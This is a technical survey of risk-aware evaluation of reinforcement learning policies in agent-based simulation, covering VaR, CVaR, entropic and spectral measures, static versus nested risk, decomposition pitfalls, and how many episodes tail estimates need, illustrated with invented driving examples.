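# Risk-aware evaluation of reinforcement learning policies by agent-based simulation

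## Policies, returns and simulated agents

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. It produces a policy, a rule that chooses an action based on what the decision-maker observes. A policy may steer a car, place orders on an exchange or answer a company's customers. Testing one on real roads or with real money is slow and sometimes dangerous, so developers often use agent-based simulation instead, a computer model in which outcomes arise from many separate agents acting and reacting step by step. The developer puts the policy among simulated drivers, traders or customers, runs the model many times and scores the results. The score is often an average. Risk-aware evaluation also includes a measure of the worst runs, because a policy with a good average can still occasionally fail badly.

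### From rewards to returns

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes the basic loop. An agent observes its environment, its policy picks an action, the environment changes, and the agent receives a reward. The reward is a number that measures how good the action was in that situation. An episode, also called a rollout or trajectory, is one complete run from a starting situation to an end, such as a car trip that finishes at the destination or in a crash. Episodes can differ in length, and each begins from a newly drawn starting situation.

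The return adds up the rewards of an episode:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. A value below 1 keeps the sum finite when a run could go on forever, and it gives early rewards more weight than late ones. Murphy notes that γ can be 1 for episodes of known length. Discounting also shrinks the effect of late disasters on the return. With γ at 0.99, a 90-point loss from a crash at step 200 lowers the return by only about 12 points. From here on, "return" means the undiscounted total reward for one episode unless a source discounts, and higher is always better.

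Policy evaluation means measuring the returns that a fixed policy produces. The policy under test is called the evaluated policy, to distinguish it from the rules that the other simulated agents follow. Even a deterministic policy gets different returns in different episodes, because the starting situation and the behaviour of the world vary. A policy therefore has a distribution of returns. The standard summary of that distribution is its expected value, which most reinforcement learning aims to maximise.

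### Other agents as part of the world

A world with several decision-makers is a game. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) defines the general version, a stochastic game, as a set of agents, a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a reward for each agent, and a transition rule. The transition rule gives the probability of each next state given the current state and all agents' actions, so what happens when the evaluated car brakes depends on whether the car behind it brakes too. In the more realistic variant, each agent receives only its own observations and must choose its actions based on what it has seen and done so far.

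A game offers no obvious answer to the question of how good one player's policy is. Evaluators get round this by holding everyone else's rules fixed. Garrido-Merchán states the result as a proposition: if all the other agents follow fixed rules, the remaining agent faces an ordinary Markov decision process, meaning a one-player problem in which the next state depends only on the current state and that player's action. Take the case of a single other agent, who chooses action b in state s with probability ρ(b | s). The one-player transition rule is then

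$$T_{\rho}(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_b \rho(b \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s, a, b)$$

where a is the evaluated policy's action, s′ is the next state and T is the transition rule of the original game. Suppose a car wants to merge and the driver in the next lane yields nine times in ten. From the merging car's side, that driver's choice is now one more source of chance, like a patch of ice.

But the formula depends on ρ, so changing the other agent's rule produces a different decision process and a different score for the same policy. Garrido-Merchán works through a small example, a zero-sum game with two states, two players and a discount factor of 0.9. When the first player chooses its first action 80% of the time and the second player chooses its own first action 25% of the time, the first player's expected return from the starting state is 6.71. The most that any policy could guarantee the first player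 against an opponent who always replies as well as possible is 4.74, so part of the 6.71 comes from the opponent's weak play. If the opponent instead makes the most damaging reply to the 80% policy in each state, the same pair of equations gives an expected return of −1.26. Garrido-Merchán concludes that a return measured this way is a property of the pair of policies, not of either policy alone.

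Fixed rules can be complex. For example, a simulated driver may grow impatient after two minutes behind a lorry. The proposition still holds if the state includes the driver's memory, although the problem becomes partially observable if the evaluated policy cannot observe that memory. The reduction fails if the other agents learn between episodes, because the decision process then changes with their rules and there is no longer a single distribution of returns to estimate.

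The proposition replaces the evaluated agent's reward with its mean over the other agents' actions. This leaves the expected return unchanged, but it would invalidate a measure of bad outcomes, because it turns a gamble between a clean merge and a collision into a certain, middling result. Measuring the worst returns requires the individual outcomes. Simulating the game with actual actions keeps them, which is much of the reason to simulate.

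### What happens in a simulation

In outline, an evaluation by agent-based simulation goes like this:

1. The program draws a starting situation, such as the positions and speeds of twenty cars.
2. Every agent, the evaluated policy included, receives its own observation.
3. Every agent chooses an action by its own rule.
4. The program updates the world from all these actions together and records the evaluated policy's reward.
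5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the episode ends, and the sum of the rewards is one return.
6. The whole procedure starts again with fresh random draws, as often as the budget allows.

Simulating a policy over many episodes produces a list of returns, one per episode. Their average estimates the policy's expected return. With 1,000 episodes, the average of the 50 lowest returns estimates the average return in the worst 5% of episodes.

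Simulated agents come in four main kinds. Replayed agents move along recorded paths whatever the evaluated policy does, which is called log replay. Rule-based agents follow hand-written formulas, such as one that sets a driver's acceleration from the gap to the car ahead. Learned agents use a model fitted to recordings of people or trained by reinforcement learning. Language-model agents work from a written description of a role and a situation, and the text they generate is their action, such as a customer's next message.

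The last three kinds of agent can respond to the evaluated policy, which makes closed-loop simulation possible, where the policy's actions affect what happens next. Replayed agents do not respond. A replayed driver will hit a car that has pulled out in front of it, where a human would probably have braked. Each kind of agent gives a different ρ in the formula above, so a policy's score need not be the same with all four.

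### Value at risk and conditional value at risk

Two measures of the bad end of a distribution recur in everything that follows. Both require a tail level α, the fraction of worst episodes under consideration. Value at risk (VaR) is the return at the boundary of that fraction:

$$\text{VaR}_\alpha(G) = \min\{x : P(G \le x) \ge \alpha\}$$

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average return within it, which one can write as the average of VaR over all tail levels up to α:

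$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(G) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha \text{VaR}_u(G)\,du$$

Finance papers often write 95% where this notation has 5%, and they tend to count losses as positive numbers, so readers comparing sources need to check the signs. CVaR came to reinforcement learning from finance. *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2000) presented a way of choosing a portfolio that calculates VaR and optimises CVaR at the same time, and pointed out that the method also works outside finance. CVaR already had other names by then, including mean shortfall and tail VaR, and many authors today call it expected shortfall.

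An invented example shows how the measures can rank two policies differently. Policy A returns 10 with probability 0.98 and −90 with probability 0.02. Policy B returns 8 with probability 0.9 and 3 with probability 0.1. A might represent a driver who saves a little time on every trip but has a serious crash on one trip in fifty, and B might represent a slower driver who sometimes gets stuck in traffic.

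| Measure | Policy A | Policy B | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 8.0 | 7.5 | A |
| VaR at 5% | 10 | 3 | A |
| CVaR at 5% | −30 | 3 | B |

The mean returns are 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 90 = 8.0 for A and 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 3 = 7.5 for B. The 5% VaR is the return 5% of the way through the episodes when they are ordered from worst to best. Crashes fill only the first 2% of A's episodes, so its VaR is the return of an ordinary trip, 10. B's VaR is 3. A therefore scores higher than B on both measures, and its lead is larger on VaR. A's VaR would still be 10 if the return from a crash were −90,000 instead of −90.

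The worst 5% of A's trips are the 2% that crash and another 3% that are ordinary, so A's CVaR is (0.02 × −90 + 0.03 × 10) / 0.05 = −30. The worst 5% of B's trips all return 3, so B's CVaR is 3, which puts B ahead by 33 points on this measure.

Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation*, work with an equivalent formula that is often easier to compute. Let q be the VaR. Then

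$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(G) = q - \frac{E[\max(q - G,\, 0)]}{\alpha}$$

The formula is the boundary minus 1/α times the average shortfall below it. For A, the boundary is 10 and the average shortfall is 0.02 × 100 = 2, so the result is 10 − 2/0.05 = −30, as before.

Filling up the quota decides the comparison between A and B. People often describe CVaR as the average of the returns at or below VaR. All of A's returns are at or below its VaR of 10, so this "tail average" is 8.0 and A beats B after all. Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, compared the competing definitions and found that most of them agree for continuous distributions but may differ when the distribution has jumps. The distribution of simulated returns always has jumps because it comes from a finite list of episodes. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss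 distributions*, extended their treatment to distributions with jumps for much the same reason, since models built on scenarios and finite samples are common. The integral definition above handles these jumps correctly.

The tail level also matters. At 2% or below, VaR for A drops to −90, so an evaluator who chose 2% instead of 5% would have seen the danger with VaR too. CVaR changes more gradually. For A it is 10 − 2/α at any α from 2% upwards, and for B it is 8 − 0.5/α from 10% upwards. The two curves cross at α = 75%, and B has the better CVaR at every tail level below that. In this example, the choice between 1%, 5% and 10% therefore doesn't affect the CVaR ranking. For other pairs of policies it can change the ranking, so a published CVaR is of little use without its tail level.

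### Three questions to keep apart

Everything above assumes that the probabilities of A and B are known. In a real evaluation they are not, which raises three questions that people easily confuse.

Which number to compute depends on the decision. An operator who makes a million small, independent bets and can absorb any single loss has good reason to use the mean, but someone deciding whether to let a car onto public roads does not. There are other options besides the mean, VaR and CVaR, and applying a risk measure to a long sequence of decisions adds complications.

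The precision of a CVaR estimate depends on the number of episodes. If an evaluator runs policy A for 100 episodes, there is about a 13% chance that none has a crash, and the estimated CVaR is then 10 instead of −30. Bourigault and colleagues store returns on a fixed grid of values, which adds a second source of error. They keep this grid error separate from the sampling error, which is the only one of the two that shrinks with more simulation. They bound the grid error by the number of steps in an episode times the widest gap in the grid.

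The remaining question is whether to trust the simulator. This is usually called validity, the degree to which a simulated score supports the decision it is used for, such as ranking two policies or accepting one. Precise estimates do not establish validity. Bourigault and colleagues measure the accuracy of their estimates against the exact CVaR of the simulated model. That is the right comparison for a sampling method, but it does not test how closely the model resembles anything outside it.

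Tail measures make this last question more pressing. Bourigault and colleagues show that when returns below the maximum are rarer than the tail level, CVaR follows directly from the mean:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(G) = \frac{E[G] - (1-\alpha)\,x_{\max}}{\alpha}$$

where x_max is the highest possible return. Policy A fits the condition, and (8 − 0.95 × 10)/0.05 gives −30 once more. With the maximum held constant, any error in the mean reappears in the CVaR multiplied by 1/α, which is 20 at the 5% level. Suppose the simulated drivers are more forgiving than real ones, so that A crashes in 0.5% of simulated episodes when the true figure is 2%. The simulated mean is 9.5 instead of 8.0, which is wrong but not wildly so. The simulated CVaR is 0 instead of −30. With a simulated crash rate below 0.35%, A would overtake B on CVaR as well, and running more episodes would only make the evaluator surer of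 the wrong ranking, since the same forgiving drivers are in every one of them.

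## Theory: what a tail-risk measure says about a sequence of decisions

Even an evaluator who knew the exact distribution of a policy's returns, from an accurate simulator and unlimited episodes, would still have to choose how to turn it into a score. The choice of measure can change the ranking. Policy A, the fast driver with rare crashes, beat policy B on the mean and VaR but lost on CVaR, and there are other measures. Sequences of decisions add another choice, because a risk measure can apply to an episode's total return or to each step.

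### Coherence

In 1999 Artzner, Delbaen, Eber and Heath proposed four properties that a measure of financial risk should have, and called a measure with all four coherent. Delage (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Methods for Risk Averse Sequential Decision Making*, states them for costs. For returns, with ρ(X) as the score of a random return X and higher scores better, they become:

| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
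|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | If X ≥ Y in every outcome, ρ(X) ≥ ρ(Y) | A policy that does at least as well whatever happens cannot score lower |
| Translation invariance | ρ(X + c) = ρ(X) + c | A guaranteed bonus of c raises the score by c |
| Positive homogeneity | ρ(λX) = λρ(X) for λ ≥ 0 | Switching from euros to cents multiplies the score by 100 |
| Subadditivity | ρ(X + Y) ≥ ρ(X) + ρ(Y) | Two gambles together score no worse than their separate scores added up |

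The last axiom is named for its form when outcomes are losses, where the inequality is reversed. The mean and CVaR satisfy all four axioms, but VaR fails the last one.

Suppose two independent bets each lose 100 with probability 4% and otherwise pay nothing. The 5% VaR of each bet is 0 because the probability of a loss is below 5%. Someone who holds both bets loses at least 100 with probability 1 − 0.96² = 7.84%, which is above 5%, so the VaR of the pair is −100, worse than the sum of the two separate VaRs.

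Testers can run into this whenever they split a job into parts. If the two bets are two junctions on a delivery route, a team that scores each junction by its 5% VaR will find nothing wrong with either, although about one trip in thirteen includes a crash. With CVaR, each junction scores −80 and the whole trip scores −103.2. The sum of the junction scores, −160, overstates the trip's risk, but subadditivity guarantees that the sum never understates it, however the two risks depend on each other.

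VaR also has a smaller ambiguity. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) defines it as the upper end of the range of possible quantiles, while the definition used so far takes the lower end. With 1,000 simulated episodes and a 5% tail, VaR is the 50th-lowest return under the lower-end definition and the 51st-lowest under the upper-end one. The difference is usually negligible, but if exactly 50 episodes end in a crash, the first value is the return from a crash and the second is the return from an ordinary trip. CVaR is the same under both definitions.

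### Entropic, spectral and entropic value at risk

CVaR ignores everything above its boundary and gives equal weight to everything below it. Three other measures distribute the weight differently. The entropic risk measure uses every episode, with a weight that grows exponentially as the return falls:

$$\text{Ent}_\beta(G) = -\frac{1}{\beta}\log E\left[e^{-\beta G}\right], \qquad \beta > 0$$

For small β this is roughly the mean minus β/2 times the variance, so it favours policies with consistent returns. As β grows, the score approaches the worst possible return. β is hard to choose because it does not correspond to a fraction of episodes and its effect depends on the units of the reward. The same β penalises risk much more heavily when returns are measured in cents instead of euros. The entropic measure is therefore not positively homogeneous, and so not coherent.

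A spectral measure is a weighted average of all the quantiles:

$$\rho_\varphi(G) = \int_0^1 \varphi(u)\,\text{VaR}_u(G)\,du$$

The weights φ(u) cannot be negative, cannot rise from worse outcomes to better ones, and must integrate to 1. Constant weights give the mean, and weights of 1/α on the worst α fraction with zero elsewhere give CVaR. An evaluator can also blend the two, so that improvement in ordinary episodes still counts but bad episodes get extra weight. However, the evaluator then has to choose and defend a whole curve instead of a single number. This freedom also makes it easier to choose, deliberately or not, a curve that favours a particular policy.

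Entropic value at risk (EVaR) goes back to a tail level and lets the formula find its own β. In the form that Hau and colleagues give, rearranged,

$$\text{EVaR}_\alpha(G) = \sup_{\beta>0}\left\{\text{Ent}_\beta(G) + \frac{\log\alpha}{\beta}\right\}$$

EVaR is coherent. Like CVaR, it equals the lowest mean return that can be reached by changing the outcome probabilities within a limit. For CVaR, no outcome may become more than 1/α times as likely as before. At the 5% level, policy A's crash probability can therefore rise from 2% to at most 40%, which gives a score of 10 − 0.4 × 100 = −30. EVaR instead limits the change in the distribution as a whole, requiring the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new distribution from the old one to be at most −log α. This allows a crash probability of about 87%, which lowers A's score to −76.6. EVaR is never higher than CVaR at the same α, so a reader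 who mistakes a 5% EVaR for the average return of the worst 5% of episodes will think the policy is worse than it is.

| Measure | Parameter | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropic | β = 0.001 | 7.90 | 7.50 |
| Entropic | β = 0.01 | 6.62 | 7.49 |
| Entropic | β = 0.1 | −50.9 | 7.37 |
| Spectral | half mean, half 5% CVaR | −11 | 5.25 |
| CVaR | α = 5% | −30 | 3 |
| EVaR | α = 5% | −76.6 | 3 |

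The ranking of A and B reverses at a β between 0.0044 and 0.0045, a threshold that is hard to guess from the description of the two drivers. In the spectral blend, B ranks above A once CVaR has more than about 1.5% of the weight. This threshold is easier to discuss, because a regulator or a safety engineer could try to say how much the worst twentieth of trips should count.

### Static and nested risk

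All the scores so far are static, meaning that the measure applies once, to the total return of the episode. A nested measure, which many authors call dynamic or recursive, applies again at every step. It starts at the end of the episode and works backwards:

$$V_t(s) = \rho\big(R_t + V_{t+1}(S_{t+1}) \,\big|\, S_t = s\big)$$

where R_t is the reward of step t and V_t(s) is the risk-adjusted score from state s onwards. With the mean as ρ, this is the ordinary recursion of reinforcement learning and gives the ordinary expected return. With CVaR, the static and nested scores can differ.

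Suppose the first step of a two-step episode leads with equal probability to one of two middle states, and all the reward comes in the second step. The return is 0 or 10 from one middle state and 4 or 6 from the other, again with equal probability, so the four returns 0, 4, 6 and 10 are equally likely. Static CVaR at 50% averages the two lowest and gives 2. Nested CVaR first takes the worst half of the returns from each middle state, which gives 0 and 4, and then takes the worst half of those two values, which gives 0.

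The gap arises because the two measures can change probabilities by different amounts. At a level of 50%, static CVaR can at most double the probability of a complete episode. Nested CVaR can double probabilities at the first step and again at the second, so the episode that ends in 0 can become four times as likely. At a level of 5%, nested CVaR can multiply an episode's probability by 8,000 over three steps. Over hundreds of steps, the nested score can be close to the worst possible return, even if that return would never occur in practice.

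Nested CVaR can also be less pessimistic than static CVaR. Suppose one middle state always returns −10 and the other returns −100 with probability 1% and 0 otherwise. Static CVaR at 50% is −10.9. Nested CVaR scores the middle states −10 and −2, then keeps only the worse score, so it gives −10. The rare −100 return has no effect on the result because it occurs in the state with the better score.

Delage describes a trade-off between static measures, which are easy to interpret but can violate consistency over time, and nested measures, which are consistent and have a step-by-step recursion but can be hard to interpret. An example from Hau and colleagues illustrates the inconsistency. An episode begins with equal probability in state 1 or state 2. State 2 always returns 10. In state 1 the policy chooses between a gamble, which returns −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6, and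 a safe action that returns 0.

Under CVaR at 75%, before the episode starts, a policy that will gamble scores 0 and a policy that will play safe scores 3.3, so playing safe is better. Once the episode has reached state 1, the gamble scores 20 at the same level and the safe action scores 0. A planner who applied the same measure at both moments would adopt the cautious plan and then abandon it. Nested CVaR rules out such reversals by construction. *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures* (2020) cites a proof that the only time-consistent measures are those that apply static ones repeatedly.

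This matters more when designing a policy than when evaluating one. A designer needs a plan they would still choose halfway through an episode, and a recursion makes the search for a good policy far easier. An evaluator is given a fixed policy and does not revise it. The policy's operator will experience complete episodes, so static CVaR, the average return over the worst complete episodes, is probably more useful. A practical objection to nested scores is also that they depend on how finely the simulator divides time. If the four returns above came from one step instead of two, nested CVaR would be 2, the same as static CVaR, even though the outcomes would be unchanged. The undiscounted entropic measure does not have this problem, because its static and nested versions are always equal.

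### Computing the static CVaR of a fixed policy

Static CVaR has no recursion in which each state passes back a single CVaR, but this does not rule out step-by-step computation. One solution is to pass back the whole distribution of returns. Let G_h(s) be the return from state s with h steps left. Then

$$P(G_h(s) \le z) = E\big[\,P(G_{h-1}(S') \le z - R)\,\big]$$

where the expectation runs over the policy's action, the reward R and the next state S′. Bourigault and colleagues use a version of this recursion in which the possible returns lie on a fixed grid. The calculation starts with zero steps left, where the return is 0 for certain. With one step left, the first middle state above has a distribution of half 0 and half 10, and the other has half 4 and half 6. With two steps left, the starting state has a quarter each of 0, 4, 6 and 10. The evaluator applies CVaR once, to this final distribution,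 and gets 2.

The other solution is to track a remaining shortfall. The earlier formula for CVaR needed only the VaR, q, and the average amount by which returns fall below q. Write U_h(s, q) for that average shortfall with h steps left. Every reward collected on the way reduces the amount still missing, which gives

$$U_h(s, q) = E\big[\,U_{h-1}(S',\, q - R)\,\big], \qquad U_0(s, q) = \max(q, 0)$$

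In the four-return example, the 50% VaR is 4. The first step gives no reward, so the threshold is still 4 in both middle states. From the first middle state, the return falls short by 4 half of the time, so the average shortfall is 2. From the second, it never falls short. The average shortfall at the start is therefore 1, and CVaR is 4 − 1/0.5 = 2, as before. If the first step had given a reward of 3, the threshold in the middle states would have been 1.

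CVaR can be computed without knowing the VaR in advance. Hau and colleagues write CVaR as the highest value of q − U/α over all thresholds q, so a wrong threshold can only give a score that is too low. For example, q = 8 gives a score of 1.

This calculation is easy to do by hand with two middle states. But with twenty simulated drivers, each with a position, a speed and perhaps a memory, there are far too many states to enumerate, so evaluators simulate complete episodes instead. The returns from these episodes are samples from the same final distribution, so evaluators can use them to estimate the static CVaR. They can't estimate nested CVaR from the returns alone, because it requires the distribution of what could have happened next from every state along the way.

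### A decomposition that can overstate CVaR

Tracking a shortfall adds a variable with no natural limits to the description of every state, which many researchers consider too expensive. In 2015 Chow and colleagues proposed tracking the tail level instead, which always lies between 0 and 1. Their method builds on a decomposition by Pflug and Pichler that uses the altered probabilities described earlier. If state s has probability p_s, and ζ_s is its altered probability, then

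$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(G) = \min_{\zeta}\sum_s \zeta_s\,\text{CVaR}_{\alpha\zeta_s/p_s}(G \mid s)$$

where the ζ_s add up to 1 and no ζ_s exceeds p_s/α. A state that becomes more likely gets a higher tail level and therefore a milder CVaR within it. In the four-return example the minimum leaves both states at their original probability of one half and both tail levels at 50%, and the result is (0 + 4)/2 = 2. Nested CVaR would move all the probability to the worse state without raising its tail level.

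For years, researchers used this decomposition in algorithms that search for policies with a high CVaR. Hau and colleagues showed that the search can go wrong no matter how finely one divides the tail levels. In their example with the gamble and the safe action, at α = 50%, gambling has a CVaR of −14 and playing safe has a CVaR of 0. The best possible CVaR is therefore 0, but the algorithm computes it as 4.

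Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, traced the error to how the recursion evaluates the policy that the algorithm returns. The policy's action depends on the tracked tail level. In the example, it gambles in state 1 when the level is above 60% and otherwise plays safe. The recursion finds its minimum with state 1 at a level of exactly 60%, where the policy plays safe, and computes 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. But a policy that plays safe returns 0 half the time and 10 the other half, so its CVaR at 50% is 0.

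Godbout and Durand derive three conditions that the tracked levels must meet together for the evaluation to be right:

1. The level starts at α, and by the end of each episode it equals α times the factor by which CVaR alters that episode's probability.
2. At every step, the levels of the possible next states average out to the current level, weighted by their original probabilities.
3. At every level along the way, the policy chooses the action that it really took.

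In the example, the worst half of the episodes are those that pass through state 1, so their probability doubles and that of the others falls to zero. The first condition then requires final levels of 100% and 0%, and the second carries these back to states 1 and 2, since 100% and 0% average to 50%. The third condition fails because the policy would gamble at a level of 100%, but it actually played safe. No set of levels therefore satisfies all three conditions. In effect, the recursion leaves out the worst case because the policy would have acted differently at that tail level, even though it would not have done so in the actual episode. Godbout and Durand give a three-action example with a similar conflict, where one condition requires a level of 100% in a state and another allows at most 50%.

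They also prove that the recursion never understates the static CVaR, so the error can only make a policy look safer than it is. For an ordinary policy, which chooses its action from the state alone, the third condition never binds and the evaluation is exact. Hau and colleagues separately proved the same result for fixed policies. The warning therefore applies to policies produced by this family of algorithms, and to developers who quote the algorithm's own value as a safety score. Running such a policy through complete episodes and taking the CVaR of the returns avoids the problem, as do the methods that track accumulated reward.

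The problem is worse for EVaR. Hau and colleagues found that an EVaR decomposition published in 2022 can overstate the score even when the policy is fixed and only one action is available. They provide a corrected version for evaluation. For VaR, a similar decomposition works for both evaluation and search.

Godbout and Durand show that sometimes no single policy is the best at every tail level α, even if it knows the tracked level. This affects how to read a policy's score at several tail levels. In their three-action example, the best policies for initial levels of 25%, 50% and 75% all reach the same state with the same tracked level of 50%, but each needs a different action there. They recommend training a separate policy for each risk profile.

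### When CVaR ranks policies as the mean does

For some kinds of policy, none of this machinery changes the ranking. The earlier formula for rare failures has a short proof. Let x* be the highest possible return, let p be the probability of anything lower, and suppose that p is smaller than α. Write L for the contribution of those lower returns to the mean, that is, each return multiplied by its probability and added up. The remaining episodes all return x*, so

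$$E[G] = L + (1-p)\,x^*$$

The worst α fraction of episodes contains every return below x* and, because p is smaller than α, some episodes that return x* as well. Their share is α − p, so

$$\alpha\,\text{CVaR}_\alpha(G) = L + (\alpha - p)\,x^*$$

Subtracting the second line from the first removes both L and p and leaves (1 − α)x*. Rearranging gives

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(G) = \frac{E[G] - (1-\alpha)\,x^*}{\alpha}$$

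Policy A crashes in only 2% of episodes, so it meets the condition at the 5% level, and the formula already gave its correct CVaR of −30.

For policies with the same x*, everything on the right except the mean is constant, so CVaR ranks them exactly as the mean does, and a published table of CVaRs adds nothing to a table of averages. Nor does CVaR distinguish rare large losses from more frequent smaller ones. A third policy, C, that returns 10 with probability 0.96 and −40 with probability 0.04 has the same mean as A, 8, and the same 5% CVaR, −30. Their CVaRs differ only at lower tail levels. At 2%, A's is −90 and C's is −40.

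The result does not cover policy B, because B's lower return has a probability of 10% and its maximum is 8 instead of 10. This is why A and B could swap ranks. For B, the formula gives −2, but the correct CVaR is 3. The right-hand side is always a lower bound on CVaR, even where failures are common, because the best 1 − α of episodes cannot average more than x*.

The result applies most often to pass-or-fail scores. If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, and the failure rate f is below α, then CVaR is 1 − f/α, which is the failure rate on another scale. If f is α or more, CVaR is 0 for every such policy and cannot rank them. Bourigault and colleagues found the rare-failure case in language-model reviews of financial questions, where one model's answers to many questions hardly varied. When returns include travel time or fuel use, hardly any episode reaches the exact maximum, so the condition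 fails and CVaR can disagree with the mean. To measure how bad failures are with a tail measure, an evaluator needs either a return with that kind of detail or a tail level below the failure rate.

### Whose losses count

When a simulation has several agents, each has its own return, but by default the evaluator records only the evaluated policy's. A policy can therefore reduce its own tail risk by making other agents worse off without the evaluator recording the harm.

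Consider an invented car that meets one cyclist per trip. It can squeeze past, which always returns 10 to the car, or wait, which always returns 8. The cyclist's return is 10 unless the car squeezes past and knocks the cyclist over, which happens on 3% of those trips and returns −90. The 5% CVaRs are:

| Return measured | Squeezing past | Waiting |
|---|---|---|
| The car's | 10 | 8 |
| The cyclist's | −50 | 10 |
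| The sum of both | −40 | 18 |

Judged only by its own return, the car that injures people scores better, both in the tail and on average. Developers usually avoid this by including a penalty for collisions in the car's reward. The size of the penalty then determines how much the cyclist's injury counts, so the CVaR reflects that harm only as well as the penalty does. A reader who sees a good tail score for a trading policy should likewise check whether the return includes anything besides the trader's own profit.

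One alternative is to score the whole system, but the tail risks of the people in it do not determine the system's tail risk. Suppose two road users each lose 100 in 4% of episodes, so that each has a 5% CVaR of −80. If their losses are independent, the CVaR of the total is −103.2, as with the two bets. If they always lose in the same episodes, it is −160, and if they never do, it is −100. Only a simulation that models the dependence between losses correctly, for example whether one car's braking causes a pile-up or only a delay, can distinguish between these cases.

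A total also lets one person's gain offset another's loss. If nineteen drivers gain 5 each and the twentieth loses 90, the total is still +5. An evaluator who does not accept that offset can take the lowest individual return in each episode and compute the CVaR of those. Another option is to pool all the individual returns and compute their CVaR. In 1,000 episodes with twenty drivers each, the worst 5% of the 20,000 returns could come from one driver in every episode or from all twenty drivers in 50 pile-ups. The pooled CVaR can be the same in both cases, but the 5% CVaR of the total would be far lower in the second.

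## Theory and numerical tests: how many simulated episodes a tail estimate needs

The outcome probabilities for policies A and B are known, so their CVaRs can be calculated exactly. A simulation produces only a sample of returns, and CVaR depends mostly on the few lowest, so an estimate can be far off even when the simulator is perfect.

### The sample estimate

Sort the n returns from lowest to highest, and let k be αn rounded up. The sample VaR is the k-th lowest return, G₍ₖ₎, and the sample CVaR is

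$$\widehat{\text{CVaR}}_\alpha = G_{(k)} - \frac{1}{\alpha n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max(G_{(k)} - G_i,\, 0)$$

When αn is a whole number, this is the average of the αn lowest returns. With 50 episodes and a 5% tail, αn is 2.5, so the two lowest returns count in full and the third-lowest counts half. The other 47 returns affect the estimate only by ranking higher. With 1,000 episodes, the estimate averages 50 returns at the 5% level but uses only one at the 0.1% level.

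If an evaluator runs policy A for 100 episodes, the estimate depends entirely on the number of crashes among them:

| Crashes | Probability | Estimated 5% CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13% | 10 |
| 1 | 27% | −10 |
| 2 | 27% | −30 |
| 3 | 18% | −50 |
| 4 | 9% | −70 |
| 5 or more | 5% | −90 |

About a quarter of such tests give the correct estimate for A, −30. In 40% of them A looks safer than it is, including the 13% with no crash, where A's estimate is also higher than B's, which is almost always the correct 3.

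Davar, Godin and Garrido (2024), in *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients*, use the simpler average of all results at or beyond the sample VaR. This works for the continuous losses they study, but with policy A it has the problem with jumps described earlier.

The sample CVaR is also a little optimistic on average. The earlier formula defines CVaR as a maximum over thresholds, and the maximum of several noisy values tends to be too high. With 20 episodes of policy A, the worst 5% is the single lowest return, and the estimate averages −23 instead of −30. With 100 episodes it averages −29.6, so this bias soon becomes much smaller than the random error.

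For large n, the standard error of the CVaR estimate is about the standard deviation of the shortfall max(q − G, 0) divided by α√n. Policy A's shortfall is 100 with probability 2% and otherwise 0, so its standard deviation is 14. At α = 5%, the standard error is 280/√n, or 28 points with 100 episodes and 2.8 points with 10,000. The standard error of A's mean is only 14/√n, so estimating CVaR to the same precision takes 400 times as many episodes. Policy A is an extreme case because all its variation lies in the tail. For normally distributed returns, estimating CVaR at 5% takes only about six times as many episodes as estimating the mean.

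### When nothing has failed yet

A test with no failures still gives an upper bound on the failure rate. If each episode fails independently with probability p, then n episodes pass without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This probability drops below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. An evaluator who sees no failures in n episodes can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 3/n.

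After 100 clean episodes, the upper limit on the crash rate is 3%, which is above policy A's true rate. A crash rate of 3% would mean a CVaR of −50, so 100 clean episodes are compatible with any CVaR from −50 to 10. This range assumes that the evaluator knows how much a crash lowers the return, which they can't learn from clean episodes.

Estimating a rare failure rate takes far more episodes than bounding it. For a failure rate p estimated from n independent episodes, the relative standard error is roughly 1/√(np), so reducing it to 10% requires about 100 observed failures. If failures occur once in a million episodes, that means 100 million episodes, which would take a single processor more than three years at one second each. Three million episodes without a failure would be enough to claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million, but such a result is likely only if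 the true rate is well below that bound. Importance sampling, which simulates rare events more often than they occur and weights the results to compensate, can considerably reduce the number of episodes needed.

### A confidence bound for CVaR

The 3/n rule only covers pass-or-fail results. Thomas and Learned-Miller (2019), in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk*, derived bounds that hold for returns with any distribution, including one with jumps. Their starting point is the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which limits how far the distribution of a sample can stray from the true one. With probability at least 1 − δ, for δ up to 0.5, the true probability of a return at or below any given value exceeds the share in the sample by at most

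$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The most pessimistic distribution within this limit takes a share ε of the episodes from the top of the list and gives them the worst possible return, x_min. The CVaR of this altered list is a lower bound on the true CVaR:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(G) \ge \frac{1}{\alpha}\left[\varepsilon\, x_{\min} + \int_0^{\alpha-\varepsilon}\widehat{\text{VaR}}_u\,du\right]$$

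If ε is at least α, the bound is x_min. Thomas and Learned-Miller wrote their version as a weighted sum of sorted results. *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) derives it as a special case of a more general result and expresses it in terms of CVaR, which is easier to interpret.

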